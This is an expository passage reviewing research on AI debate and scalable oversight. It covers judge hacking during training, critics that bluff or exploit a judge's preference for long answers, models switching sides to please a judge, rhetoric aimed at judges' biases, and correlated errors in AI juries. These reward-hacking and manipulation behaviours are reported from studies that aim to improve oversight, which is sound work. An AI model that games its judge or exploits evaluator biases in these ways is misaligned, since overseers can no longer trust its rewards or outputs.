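In most of the experiments so far, the debaters were already trained models that were instructed to argue. Elasky and colleagues deliberately did not study the value of debate for training. Training is a harder test because it reinforces whatever raises the debaters' reward, and exploiting a judge's mistake raises it as much as being right does.

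Even crude optimisation finds such mistakes quickly. Suppose a model has 100 equally likely answers to a question, and the judge scores 99 of them sensibly but gives its highest score to the other one, which is wrong. A model that answers at random gives that answer 1% of the time. If it writes ten drafts and submits the one the judge scores highest, it submits the wrong answer 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of the time. With 100 drafts, the figure is 63%, even though the judge still misjudges only one answer in 100. This is judge hacking, the form of reward hacking that exploits the judge's errors.

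*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters could help a judge. Two copies of a small Llama model argued about stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could not read. The model wrote two speeches for each turn, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the side it argued for. The judge became four percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge produced no such gain.

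The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the trained consultant mostly repeated its earlier quotations. Rebuttals seem to have mattered little, since the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two opposing consultants who never saw each other's arguments. So the debaters had mainly learned to supply more evidence from a text the judge couldn't see, and debate already helped in that setting without training.

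### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues removed the hidden text in their 2026 experiments. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both solver and critic. The problems are like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The model reasons privately in both roles, and the judge sees only the final text.

The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed during training. The solver's reward r is its share of the judge's votes, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. The judge can solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The model being trained starts slightly below that and soon overtakes it, so training creates a capability gap between it and the judge.

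Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because they knew the answers. They compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge reads the solution without a critic. They used the true answers only to measure the results, except in one model, which they trained with those answers as its reward to estimate the best result an accurate judge could produce.

After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't require the critic to be honest, as long as its arguments push the solver towards correct solutions. In a post about the study, they compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the merits of the case.

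### Rising reward, falling accuracy

To detect judge hacking, the researchers tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. FP is the number of incorrect solutions it accepts, and TN is the number it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

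Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. The judge accepts 60 of the right ones and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives an average reward of 0.66 and an MCC of 0.64. The solver then learns to please the judge without getting better at mathematics. The judge now accepts 68 of the right solutions and 24 of the wrong ones, so the average reward rises to 0.92 while the MCC falls to 0.29.

Kenton and colleagues saw this pattern when there was no critic. The reward kept rising, but accuracy on new problems peaked early and then fell. The solver learned ways to impress the judge that had nothing to do with the mathematics, and 30% of the way through training, one of them appeared in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

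With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and did not collapse. The researchers also pitted solvers against critics from slightly different stages of training, and saw no clear sign of the cycles Irving and colleagues had worried about, in which debaters forget how to expose lies.

Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% with the true answers as the reward. Debate therefore recovered

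(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

of the gap between the judge's reward and a perfect one. This percentage is quite uncertain, partly because the top figure comes from a single run. If that figure were 75.9%, the lower end of its plausible range, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. The researchers also treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge makes them overconfident that debate's peak was really higher.

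They consider the two-point gain less important than the fact that accuracy held up. A developer without a critic gets 72.6% only by stopping training at the right moment, which requires the true answers to identify. On the tasks debate is meant for, the developer would not have those answers, and the rising reward would make it look as if training was still going well.

However, the comparison isn't entirely even. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. So by any given step, the solver in the debate runs had less opportunity to learn to hack the judge. Slower training doesn't obviously explain why accuracy levelled off at a higher peak, but a baseline with the same learning rate and share of each batch would show how much of the difference comes from slower training.

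Some simpler remedies failed. The solver hacked the judge faster when the judge had to choose the better of two solutions than when it assessed only one. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after that peak.

### What the critic learned

The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its criticism to a solution it has already read, while the solver has to prepare for every possible criticism. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of criticisms, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every exchange by exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers. This made the solver's accuracy collapse. Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

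Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse, but they also restrict honest criticism, since some errors take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers would prefer a restriction that doesn't hinder honest criticism, or a judge strong enough to make limits unnecessary.

Even with a word limit, the critic didn't stay honest. Its instructions were to act as an honest broker, confirm correct solutions and help the judge reach the right conclusion. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. A critic instructed to find the strongest evidence against every solution ended up behaving the same way. Since the reward was 1 − r, conceding a correct solution lowered the critic's reward under both sets of instructions.

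Even when the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, the reward gradually trained it to stop, and it reached a similar peak accuracy. This is encouraging, but the researchers call it a relatively mild test. A model that had acquired a dishonest aim through earlier training might be harder to correct than one that was following a prompt.

Another experiment weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped, even though the critic relied mostly on bluffs, including invented errors, and the judge often believed them. Giving the solver a rebuttal helped further, bringing its accuracy close to that achieved with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, a rebuttal had made no difference.

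This is better evidence that replies help than the earlier experiments with untrained debaters, because a judge that can't solve the problem itself needs replies more. But the replies were not very good. The solver used its rebuttal partly to accuse the critic and add emphasis, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they had hoped for different behaviour.

Another experiment tested whether the critic was unable to recognise errors. It froze the solver and used the true answers to train a critic in two ways. When the critic was rewarded for classifying solutions correctly itself, it learned to do so reasonably well. When it was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could therefore tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but had trouble conveying this to the judge. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely, or its verdicts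 may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from. In either case, a better critic might not help much.

The judge's task may also have made criticism less useful. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, and an answer can be correct even if one of the steps is wrong. After the critic exposes a real flaw, the judge may therefore have to solve the problem itself to reach a verdict, which debate should, in theory, make unnecessary.

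### When the critic beats the judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a concurrent one that had a less reassuring result. The other experiment also used a solver, a critic and a weaker judge, but its mathematics problems were easier. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse during training.

Kenton and colleagues note that the model in that experiment, Qwen3-30B, could already solve and assess most of the problems, and they think this is why the researchers restricted its reasoning. Their own model still had a lot to learn in both roles. They also used more capable models and updated all of the model's parameters. But their critic also overwhelmed the judge until they imposed a word limit, so that limit may explain as much of the difference as the choice of problems.

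A solver can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose a harsh critic persuades the judge to accept only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A right solution still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training can still favour it. The same judge would be of little use to an official with one decision to make, because it rejects four out of five correct answers. And if the critic persuaded the judge to reject everything, the solver would have nothing to learn from.

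Training can also fail. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models for prover-estimator debate, in which one debater splits up a claim and the other estimates how probable the parts are. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimates or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou conclude that even when a protocol has the right incentives, ordinary training may not lead models to the honest strategy. The result is weak evidence about larger models, because theirs had only about a billion parameters and the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability even before training.

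### Choosing the best of many drafts

Reinforcement learning is expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper substitute, also in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each criticism. A weaker model judged the results. The researchers could then simulate a solver that submits the best of n drafts, as in the example with 100 answers, and a critic that does the same. If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom among N by the judge's score, the solver submits it with probability

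(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

For the top solution out of 50, this is 2% when n = 1 and about 18% when n = 10. Because the formula gives the result for any n, the researchers could vary the pressure on each player without generating new drafts. Generating the original drafts still cost about $500 per problem.

On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest made the solver less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this and also reduced judge hacking on formal mathematical proofs. Rebuttals helped with programming and grid puzzles but made accuracy worse on the proofs. The gains on programming and puzzles remained when the solver without a critic had a comparable amount of extra text to think in, so extra computing power doesn't fully explain them.

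Optimising the critic made almost no difference to the solver's accuracy, and a critic that simply followed instructions provided nearly all the benefit. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, having a critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than having no critic.

Both results could be right, because the two methods apply different kinds of pressure. Choosing among drafts selects from what the model already writes, one problem at a time. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so a trick that works on one problem can spread to all of them, and the solver has many chances to learn how to get past a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment lists this spread as something its method can't capture.

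Other features of the experiment may also have hidden the value of a better critic. The debaters did no private reasoning, a choice made to save money. Critics often raised several false objections before reaching a real flaw, which made the judge suspicious. The judge also did no reasoning and gave its verdict in a single token. The main results cover only 28 problems, and the measurements became noisier as the pressure on the critic increased, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

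### What makes a judge easy to hack?

Kenton and colleagues write that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it trains. This could be because of the gap in ability between the two, or because a weaker judge is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, whoever wrote them. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, which changes both the gap and the judge's accuracy.

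Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two explanations by training two small models against a range of judges, without debate. The tasks were school mathematics problems, and there were 12 pairings of model and judge. Wang measured how far the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers had moved from its starting level towards 100%. With one judge it went from 26.5% to about 86%, which gives

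(0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265) ≈ 0.81.

Judges that ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably before training were fooled less by the end of it (rank correlation −0.69). The gap between judge and model was a less reliable predictor. One comparison paired a 3-billion-parameter judge with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and a 7-billion-parameter judge with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The gap was larger in the first pair, but the model in that pair fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner.

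With only 12 pairings, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised, and that judge could solve the problems about as well as the model. The experiment therefore barely tests the situation debate is meant for, in which the judge is clearly weaker.

The study shows that size is a poor guide when choosing a judge. Judges from three families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 on Wang's measure. Most of the wrong answers that fooled them were ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. The judge that was hardest to hack accepted a solution that was correct until its last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

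None of the pairings raised a model's accuracy on new problems by more than four points. When the reward was based on true answers, the same training raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but did not clearly improve the smaller one's. At least for the larger model, the judge's errors seem to have wasted training that could have improved its mathematics.

### Which of the judge's errors spread?

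A judge's mistake on one training question does limited harm if the model repeats it only on that question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what carries over to new questions. In 814 training runs, again without debate, models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

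When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new ones. A judge's doubts about a whole *type* of question spread much further. One judge had to be strict, because models trained with a lenient one learned to answer everything. At its strictest setting, it rejected any answer it considered less than 98% likely to be correct, including "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it rated at 96%.

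The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states that the model answered correctly. The judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" to 98% of the new questions about former capitals that it had answered correctly before training. It hadn't forgotten the answers, since it still got 94% right when the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know". It still named the capitals of present-day countries.

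To check that those few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied a less strict judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers. The model refused to answer questions about 5% of the former capitals it knew when all twelve answers counted as correct, and 90% when they all counted as wrong.

In a result that may be related, Kenton and colleagues found that the difference in reward between training problems and new ones was much smaller when the reward came from an AI judge than when it came from true answers. They suggest that learning to exploit the judge generalises more easily than learning to solve the problems, because a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, learning to exploit the judge on a few problems could affect the model's behaviour on many others.

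This makes the remaining human task harder. In their post, Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to give the rewards, partly because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for people to read. People would design the debate rules and revise them after auditing the results. But in Yue and Vance's experiments, overall accuracy and the share of "I don't know" answers looked much the same as under an equally strict grader that rejected answers at random. Auditors would have to compare results by type of question to notice the loss, and few would think to separate questions about the capitals of former states from questions about the capitals of present ones.

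## Which errors of judgment can debaters exploit, and do juries help?

A judge who misreads a sentence because they are tired will probably read it correctly the next day. If errors like this leave judges right 80% of the time on some question, the majority of eleven independent verdicts will be right about 99% of the time. But a judge who thinks heavy objects always fall faster than light ones will give the same wrong answer every day, and so will everyone else who believes it, so collecting more verdicts doesn't correct this systematic error. Geoffrey Irving argues in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that a protocol can handle random errors by sampling enough answers, but can escape systematic ones only by asking different questions.

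Debaters make a judge's systematic errors more dangerous. In a talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argued that debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. The judge's average accuracy then matters less than whether a debater can find the cases the judge gets wrong.

Trained debaters do learn to exploit judges' errors. Kenton and colleagues' critic, for example, learned to exploit its judge's preference for long answers. Models may also adapt their position to the judge before the debate begins. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave four models 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, and let them choose which side to defend. When the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with the model's own, the models often switched to the judge's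 side. Without that description, they rarely departed from their own views. Expecting an opponent didn't reliably discourage switching. The two OpenAI models switched more often before a debate than before a consultancy, where they would argue unopposed.

### Rhetoric aimed at known biases

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric could exploit human judges' biases. The debates were about four detective stories with known solutions, which the judges hadn't read. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four techniques: anchoring the judge on early information, logical fallacies, jargon, or extra length. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

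The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the separate techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own.

Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI models in the intended direction and none in the other. This selection probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, although a debater in training would also keep whatever worked. A more serious problem is that the other side's speeches stayed unchanged, so nobody pointed out the fallacy or asked what the jargon meant. The experiment therefore shows that rhetoric sways people when no one objects to it, but debate is supposed to work because an opponent does object.

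Weak evidence suggests that objections would help. About 30% of the people who read a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulated side, and they sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other readers. But they identified it after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest were right 46% of the time. Instructing judges to look for such evidence might help, but the judges who cited it may just have had easier stories or been better at the task.

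### Who speaks first

Liu and colleagues also found that people were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and only 41% when it spoke second. They interpret this as a preference for the first speaker. However, the order was fixed within each story. The honest side opened in two stories and the dishonest side in the other two, so the second pair may just have been harder. Judges chose the first speaker about 60% of the time in both pairs, which fits the researchers' interpretation, but four stories are too few to tell whether it is right.

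In 2025, Carro and colleagues found the opposite preference in an AI judge, which favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings of models when debaters took turns. The second speakers may have partly earned this advantage, because they could reply to the other side's latest argument, while nobody could answer their closing words. To avoid this problem, Carro and colleagues had both debaters write simultaneously in their 2026 study. That removes the extra chance to reply, but the order in which a judge reads the arguments can still have an effect, and it misled the small AI judges in that study.

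### Do two persuasive opponents cancel out?

AI is now more persuasive than very good human debaters, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the issues and had three weeks' notice. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than these debaters did. It was still more persuasive after the debaters were coached with the AI that had beaten them.

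When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero, and the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Without those limits, the AI produced 294 words per message almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote about 54 and took a minute and a half. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well. People also seemed largely unable to tell when claims were false, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that their partner had lied.

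The limit changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which of them affected persuasion. The persuasive effects also faded, and AI's fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. This fading helps little in debate, because the judge gives a verdict straight away.

But in each of these conversations, nobody argued the other side. Suppose a judge who saw only the evidence would pick the true answer with odds of 3 to 2, or 60% of the time, and a skilled speaker triples the odds of whichever side they take. If only the speaker arguing for the false answer is skilled, the odds become 3 to 6, and the judge picks the true answer a third of the time. If both speakers are skilled, their effects cancel out and the odds are 9 to 6, which is the same 60% as with the evidence alone.

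Debate as an oversight method depends on skill helping both sides equally. If judges find more claims more persuasive regardless of accuracy, a liar who can invent claims has more material than an opponent who sticks to true ones. Refuting a claim also usually takes more words than making it, so under equal word limits an honest debater may have to choose between answering false claims and making their own case. Verified quotations reduce the liar's advantage. But matching the debaters' skill doesn't cancel a judge's own bias toward one side, and if the dishonest debater argues for that side, the honest one may have no argument that can overcome the bias.

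Experiments offer mildly encouraging evidence that the skills of opposing debaters offset each other. Khan and colleagues found that making both debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate, though those debaters had verified quotations. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* returned to the 2018 idea of revealing parts of an image to a judge. With a judge that did not adapt, consultancy led to worse verdicts as the agent became more capable, while accuracy with debate stayed flat, so the opponents' skills did roughly cancel out. But debate was barely more accurate than averaging the judge's verdicts over random parts of the image, so the opponent mostly protected the judge from manipulation and added little information.

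Sincerity could give the honest side an advantage. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiments, all four models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. The researchers take this as evidence that lying convincingly is hard. The judge's beliefs could also explain the result. The judge was another language model, and it tended to pick the same side of a question whoever argued for it (84.5% of the time when the debaters wrote simultaneously). Language models probably share many opinions, so a debater defending its own belief would often have been defending the judge's belief too, and might have won for that reason. Carro and colleagues leave measuring the judge's beliefs to future work.

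Good writing did not indicate that a debater believed its argument. When a different model compared arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

### The arithmetic of juries

Voudouris suggests debate-by-jury as a partial remedy. Several people judge the same debate, and the majority decides. If three independent jurors are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right with probability

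3(0.6)² − 2(0.6)³ = 1.08 − 0.432 = 0.648.

Now let a debater choose a question that hits a bias most people share, so that each juror is right only 40% of the time:

3(0.4)² − 2(0.4)³ = 0.48 − 0.128 = 0.352.

The same procedure that removed errors now adds them, and larger juries make it worse:

| Jurors | Majority right, if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
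|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A jury can do well on ordinary tests and still do worse than a single judge when debaters exploit a bias the jurors share. Suppose a test has 100 questions, of which 90 are ordinary and 10 trigger a shared bias. Each juror is right 70% of the time on the ordinary questions and 40% on the others, which averages 67%. A jury of three is right 78.4% of the time on the ordinary questions and 35.2% on the others, or 74% overall, so a developer would reasonably conclude that juries work. But if debaters learn to trigger the shared bias in every debate, a single judge is right 40% of the time and the jury 35%.

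Measuring the correlation between jurors' errors wouldn't reveal the danger either. In this example it is only about 0.04, because the ten questions are a small part of the test. Jurors who never confer can look almost independent on average, yet fail together on the questions a debater would exploit. Something like this may have happened in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, where voting helped overall but panels that mostly held a mistaken belief stayed below 50%.

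A developer would therefore need to test juries on each type of question, including the questions that trained debaters steer towards, because a debater can exploit even one type that most jurors get wrong.

### How independent are AI jurors?

For AI jurors, errors are strongly correlated even without anyone steering. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By the formula for correlated evidence given earlier, the nine votes are worth

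9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent ones, and no number of further models like these could bring the total above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%, and the best single model scored 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Using models from different companies hardly helped, since the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Weighting each model's vote by its accuracy gained 0.2 points on this test.

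Kohli estimates that people's votes are about twice as independent as models' votes. But the comparison counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so it can't detect the biases most people share, which debaters would exploit. Some of the models' supposed errors may also be cases where the people were wrong. However, the models' errors were just as correlated on a second kind of test, with fixed answers.

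In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematics, code and common misconceptions. They estimated a correlation of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. This correlation is between the underlying scores behind the models' yes-or-no votes. For models that are right 80% of the time, it corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.37 between errors, which roughly agrees with Kohli's figure.

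They also give a formula for the error that remains in an infinitely large jury, if every member is right with probability p and the underlying correlation is ρ:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the result is Φ(−0.842/0.775) ≈ 0.139. Even an infinitely large jury would therefore be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for a single juror.

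Asking one model repeatedly is even less useful. Li and Hai found that the median correlation between repeated votes by the same model was practically 1. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) estimated 0.66 to 0.97, depending on the model. One small judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Strongly correlated votes at least can't amplify an error much, because a jury of near-copies behaves like one juror. Juries of different models may also add little when their members are already good. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), three-model juries drawn from the best small judges gained 0.06 percentage points, on tasks where the judges could see the reference answer.

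Developers can also change how many votes an answer needs. Accepting a wrong answer is particularly harmful in training, so they might require unanimity. When three jurors each accept a wrong answer a quarter of the time, all three accept it only 1.6% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 25% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. Li and Hai chose thresholds according to the relative harm of accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one, which reduced expected losses by about 16% compared with a simple majority. More than four-fifths of the reduction came from considering these harms, and the rest from allowing for correlation between jurors' mistakes.

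None of these AI juries faced a debater looking for errors they shared, so they would probably do worse in debate than these results suggest. Similarly, nine human jurors with the same training and the same misconception may be less useful than three with different training and different misconceptions. Voudouris also says that juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can amplify error when jurors share biases.

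### Protocols that allow for some wrong answers

Researchers can prepare for known errors of judgment. *Can we trust the judge* proposes including known cognitive biases in adversarial training and modelling judges with signal detection theory, which measures a judge's ability to tell true claims from false ones separately from a general tendency to say yes. Such a model might include confirmation bias, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues describe in *Confirmation Bias* as a challenge for scalable oversight.

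In his 2025 proposal, Irving assumes that people wrongly answer at most a small fraction ε of questions from some distribution μ, but that we don't know which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may pick a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ and replace the human answers to them with anything he likes.

Letting Alice's opponent, Bob, choose which answers are wrong protects the judge from unknown errors. If her argument survives the worst set of wrong answers Bob can choose, it will also survive the wrong answers people actually give, provided there aren't too many. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to errors on a fraction ε of the questions.

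Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε = 1%, so Bob can replace 100 answers. If Alice's case depends on a single answer, he can replace it and she loses, even if she was right. If it depends on a majority of 201 answers that all support her, he can reverse 100 of them and she still wins by 101 to 100.

Bob's set is far too large to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate. Whenever a question goes to a human, Cliff decides whether to reject the answer and is then reset so that he can't adapt to what has happened. Random sampling checks that he doesn't reject too many answers. But Cliff would have to work out in advance what he might want to reject anywhere in the debate, which could be very hard. Irving is also unsure how much of the guarantee holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

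It is also hard to choose μ, the distribution of questions over which human error is measured. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters ask them strange questions that fall mostly within that 1%. The low error rate on normal questions would then be little evidence that the answers the debate relies on are correct. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

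In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could decide what ε should be. Irving wanted assumptions that experiments could verify, but for many of the questions that matter, there are no known answers to check people's answers against. Wei Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive. The questions relevant to whether one particular computer program ever stops running, for example, are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could replace every relevant answer and stay within his limit. If the example above had ten billion possible questions instead of 10,000, he could replace 100 million answers, probably enough to cover any one subject.

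In reply to the question about ε, Irving suggested that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on a team with more expertise and time. If such a team overturned 12 of 1,000 ordinary verdicts, that would suggest an error rate of at least roughly 1.2%, assuming the team was right and the 1,000 questions were a fair sample from μ. Irving acknowledges that μ is hard to know. The estimate would also miss every error that the team shared with the ordinary judges, and juries can't remove those errors either.

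Irving also suggested raising ε until the protocol stops making progress on the task, then lowering it a little. He said this option "isn't amazing". It gives the largest error rate that developers can allow for, but people's real error rate may be higher.

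## How well do simpler forms of AI help work?

Developers can also try to reduce people's errors with help that is simpler than a debate. An AI can give the judge a list of faults in an answer, evidence about it, questions to look into, or a solution written to be easy to check. For AI judges, a critic's opening message gave most of debate's benefit, so these forms of help are worth testing with people.

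### A list of faults

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked people to find faults in summaries of stories and articles. Those who saw eight criticisms written by a model found about 50% more faults.

Reviewers might simply have accepted whatever the model suggested. To test this, the researchers had people write some summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers found the flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The summaries' writers considered a similar share of the reviewers' criticisms valid in both cases, 71% with help and 73% without. But reviewers wrote more criticisms with help, so these percentages imply that valid criticisms rose from about 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

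In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and rated criticisms of it, and the critic learned from those ratings. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who took about 50 minutes per review. For naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred its reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

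CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When it objected to an answer, a second person read the objection and agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had a serious problem. Without a critic, a second person gave such answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24% seems to cover only answers the critic had objected to. Most of the objections did not reveal a serious problem.

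CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer lists of criticisms included more real bugs but also more nonexistent ones. Lists edited by contractors had fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT's unedited lists and about as many real ones. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added them.

A shared list may also make reviewers agree too much. In a very small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The difference could easily be chance. But if the critique caused the agreement, collecting four opinions would do little to correct its mistakes.

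### Evidence without a verdict

Rater assistance is AI help for people who rate a model's output. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested several versions at Google DeepMind. Raters had to decide whether individual sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and the majority vote of human raters about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to

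87.7% + (280 / 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 89.3%.

The researchers picked the confidence cut-off that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

They then showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's work on the difficult sentences. Only the version that showed search results and quoted evidence, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy. When the hidden verdict was right, raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, they did about as well as without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

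Also showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Another group saw two complete arguments, one for and one against the sentence being accurate. This one-turn debate didn't help when the AI was right or hurt when it was wrong, and Jain and colleagues suggest people may have ignored it.

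In a later round, when raters had more practice, evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy, and showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help. The study's best result, 91.3% accuracy, came from combining the AI's confident verdicts with those of people who saw evidence. Using unassisted raters instead gave 89.3%, but many of the people who saw evidence may have had more practice. In the later round, the combination with unassisted raters reached 90.3%.

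### When the system is usually right

Recchia and colleagues, led by Gabriel Recchia of Modulo Research, tested whether an AI could help people check its own answers. They presented the study at AAAI, a major AI conference, in 2026. The main experiment involved 106 British freelancers, who answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The subjects were contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question went like this:

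1. The participant estimated how likely each answer was to be right.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its argument. The researchers had warned them that GPT-4 was usually right but sometimes wrong, and 36 of its 48 answers were in fact right.
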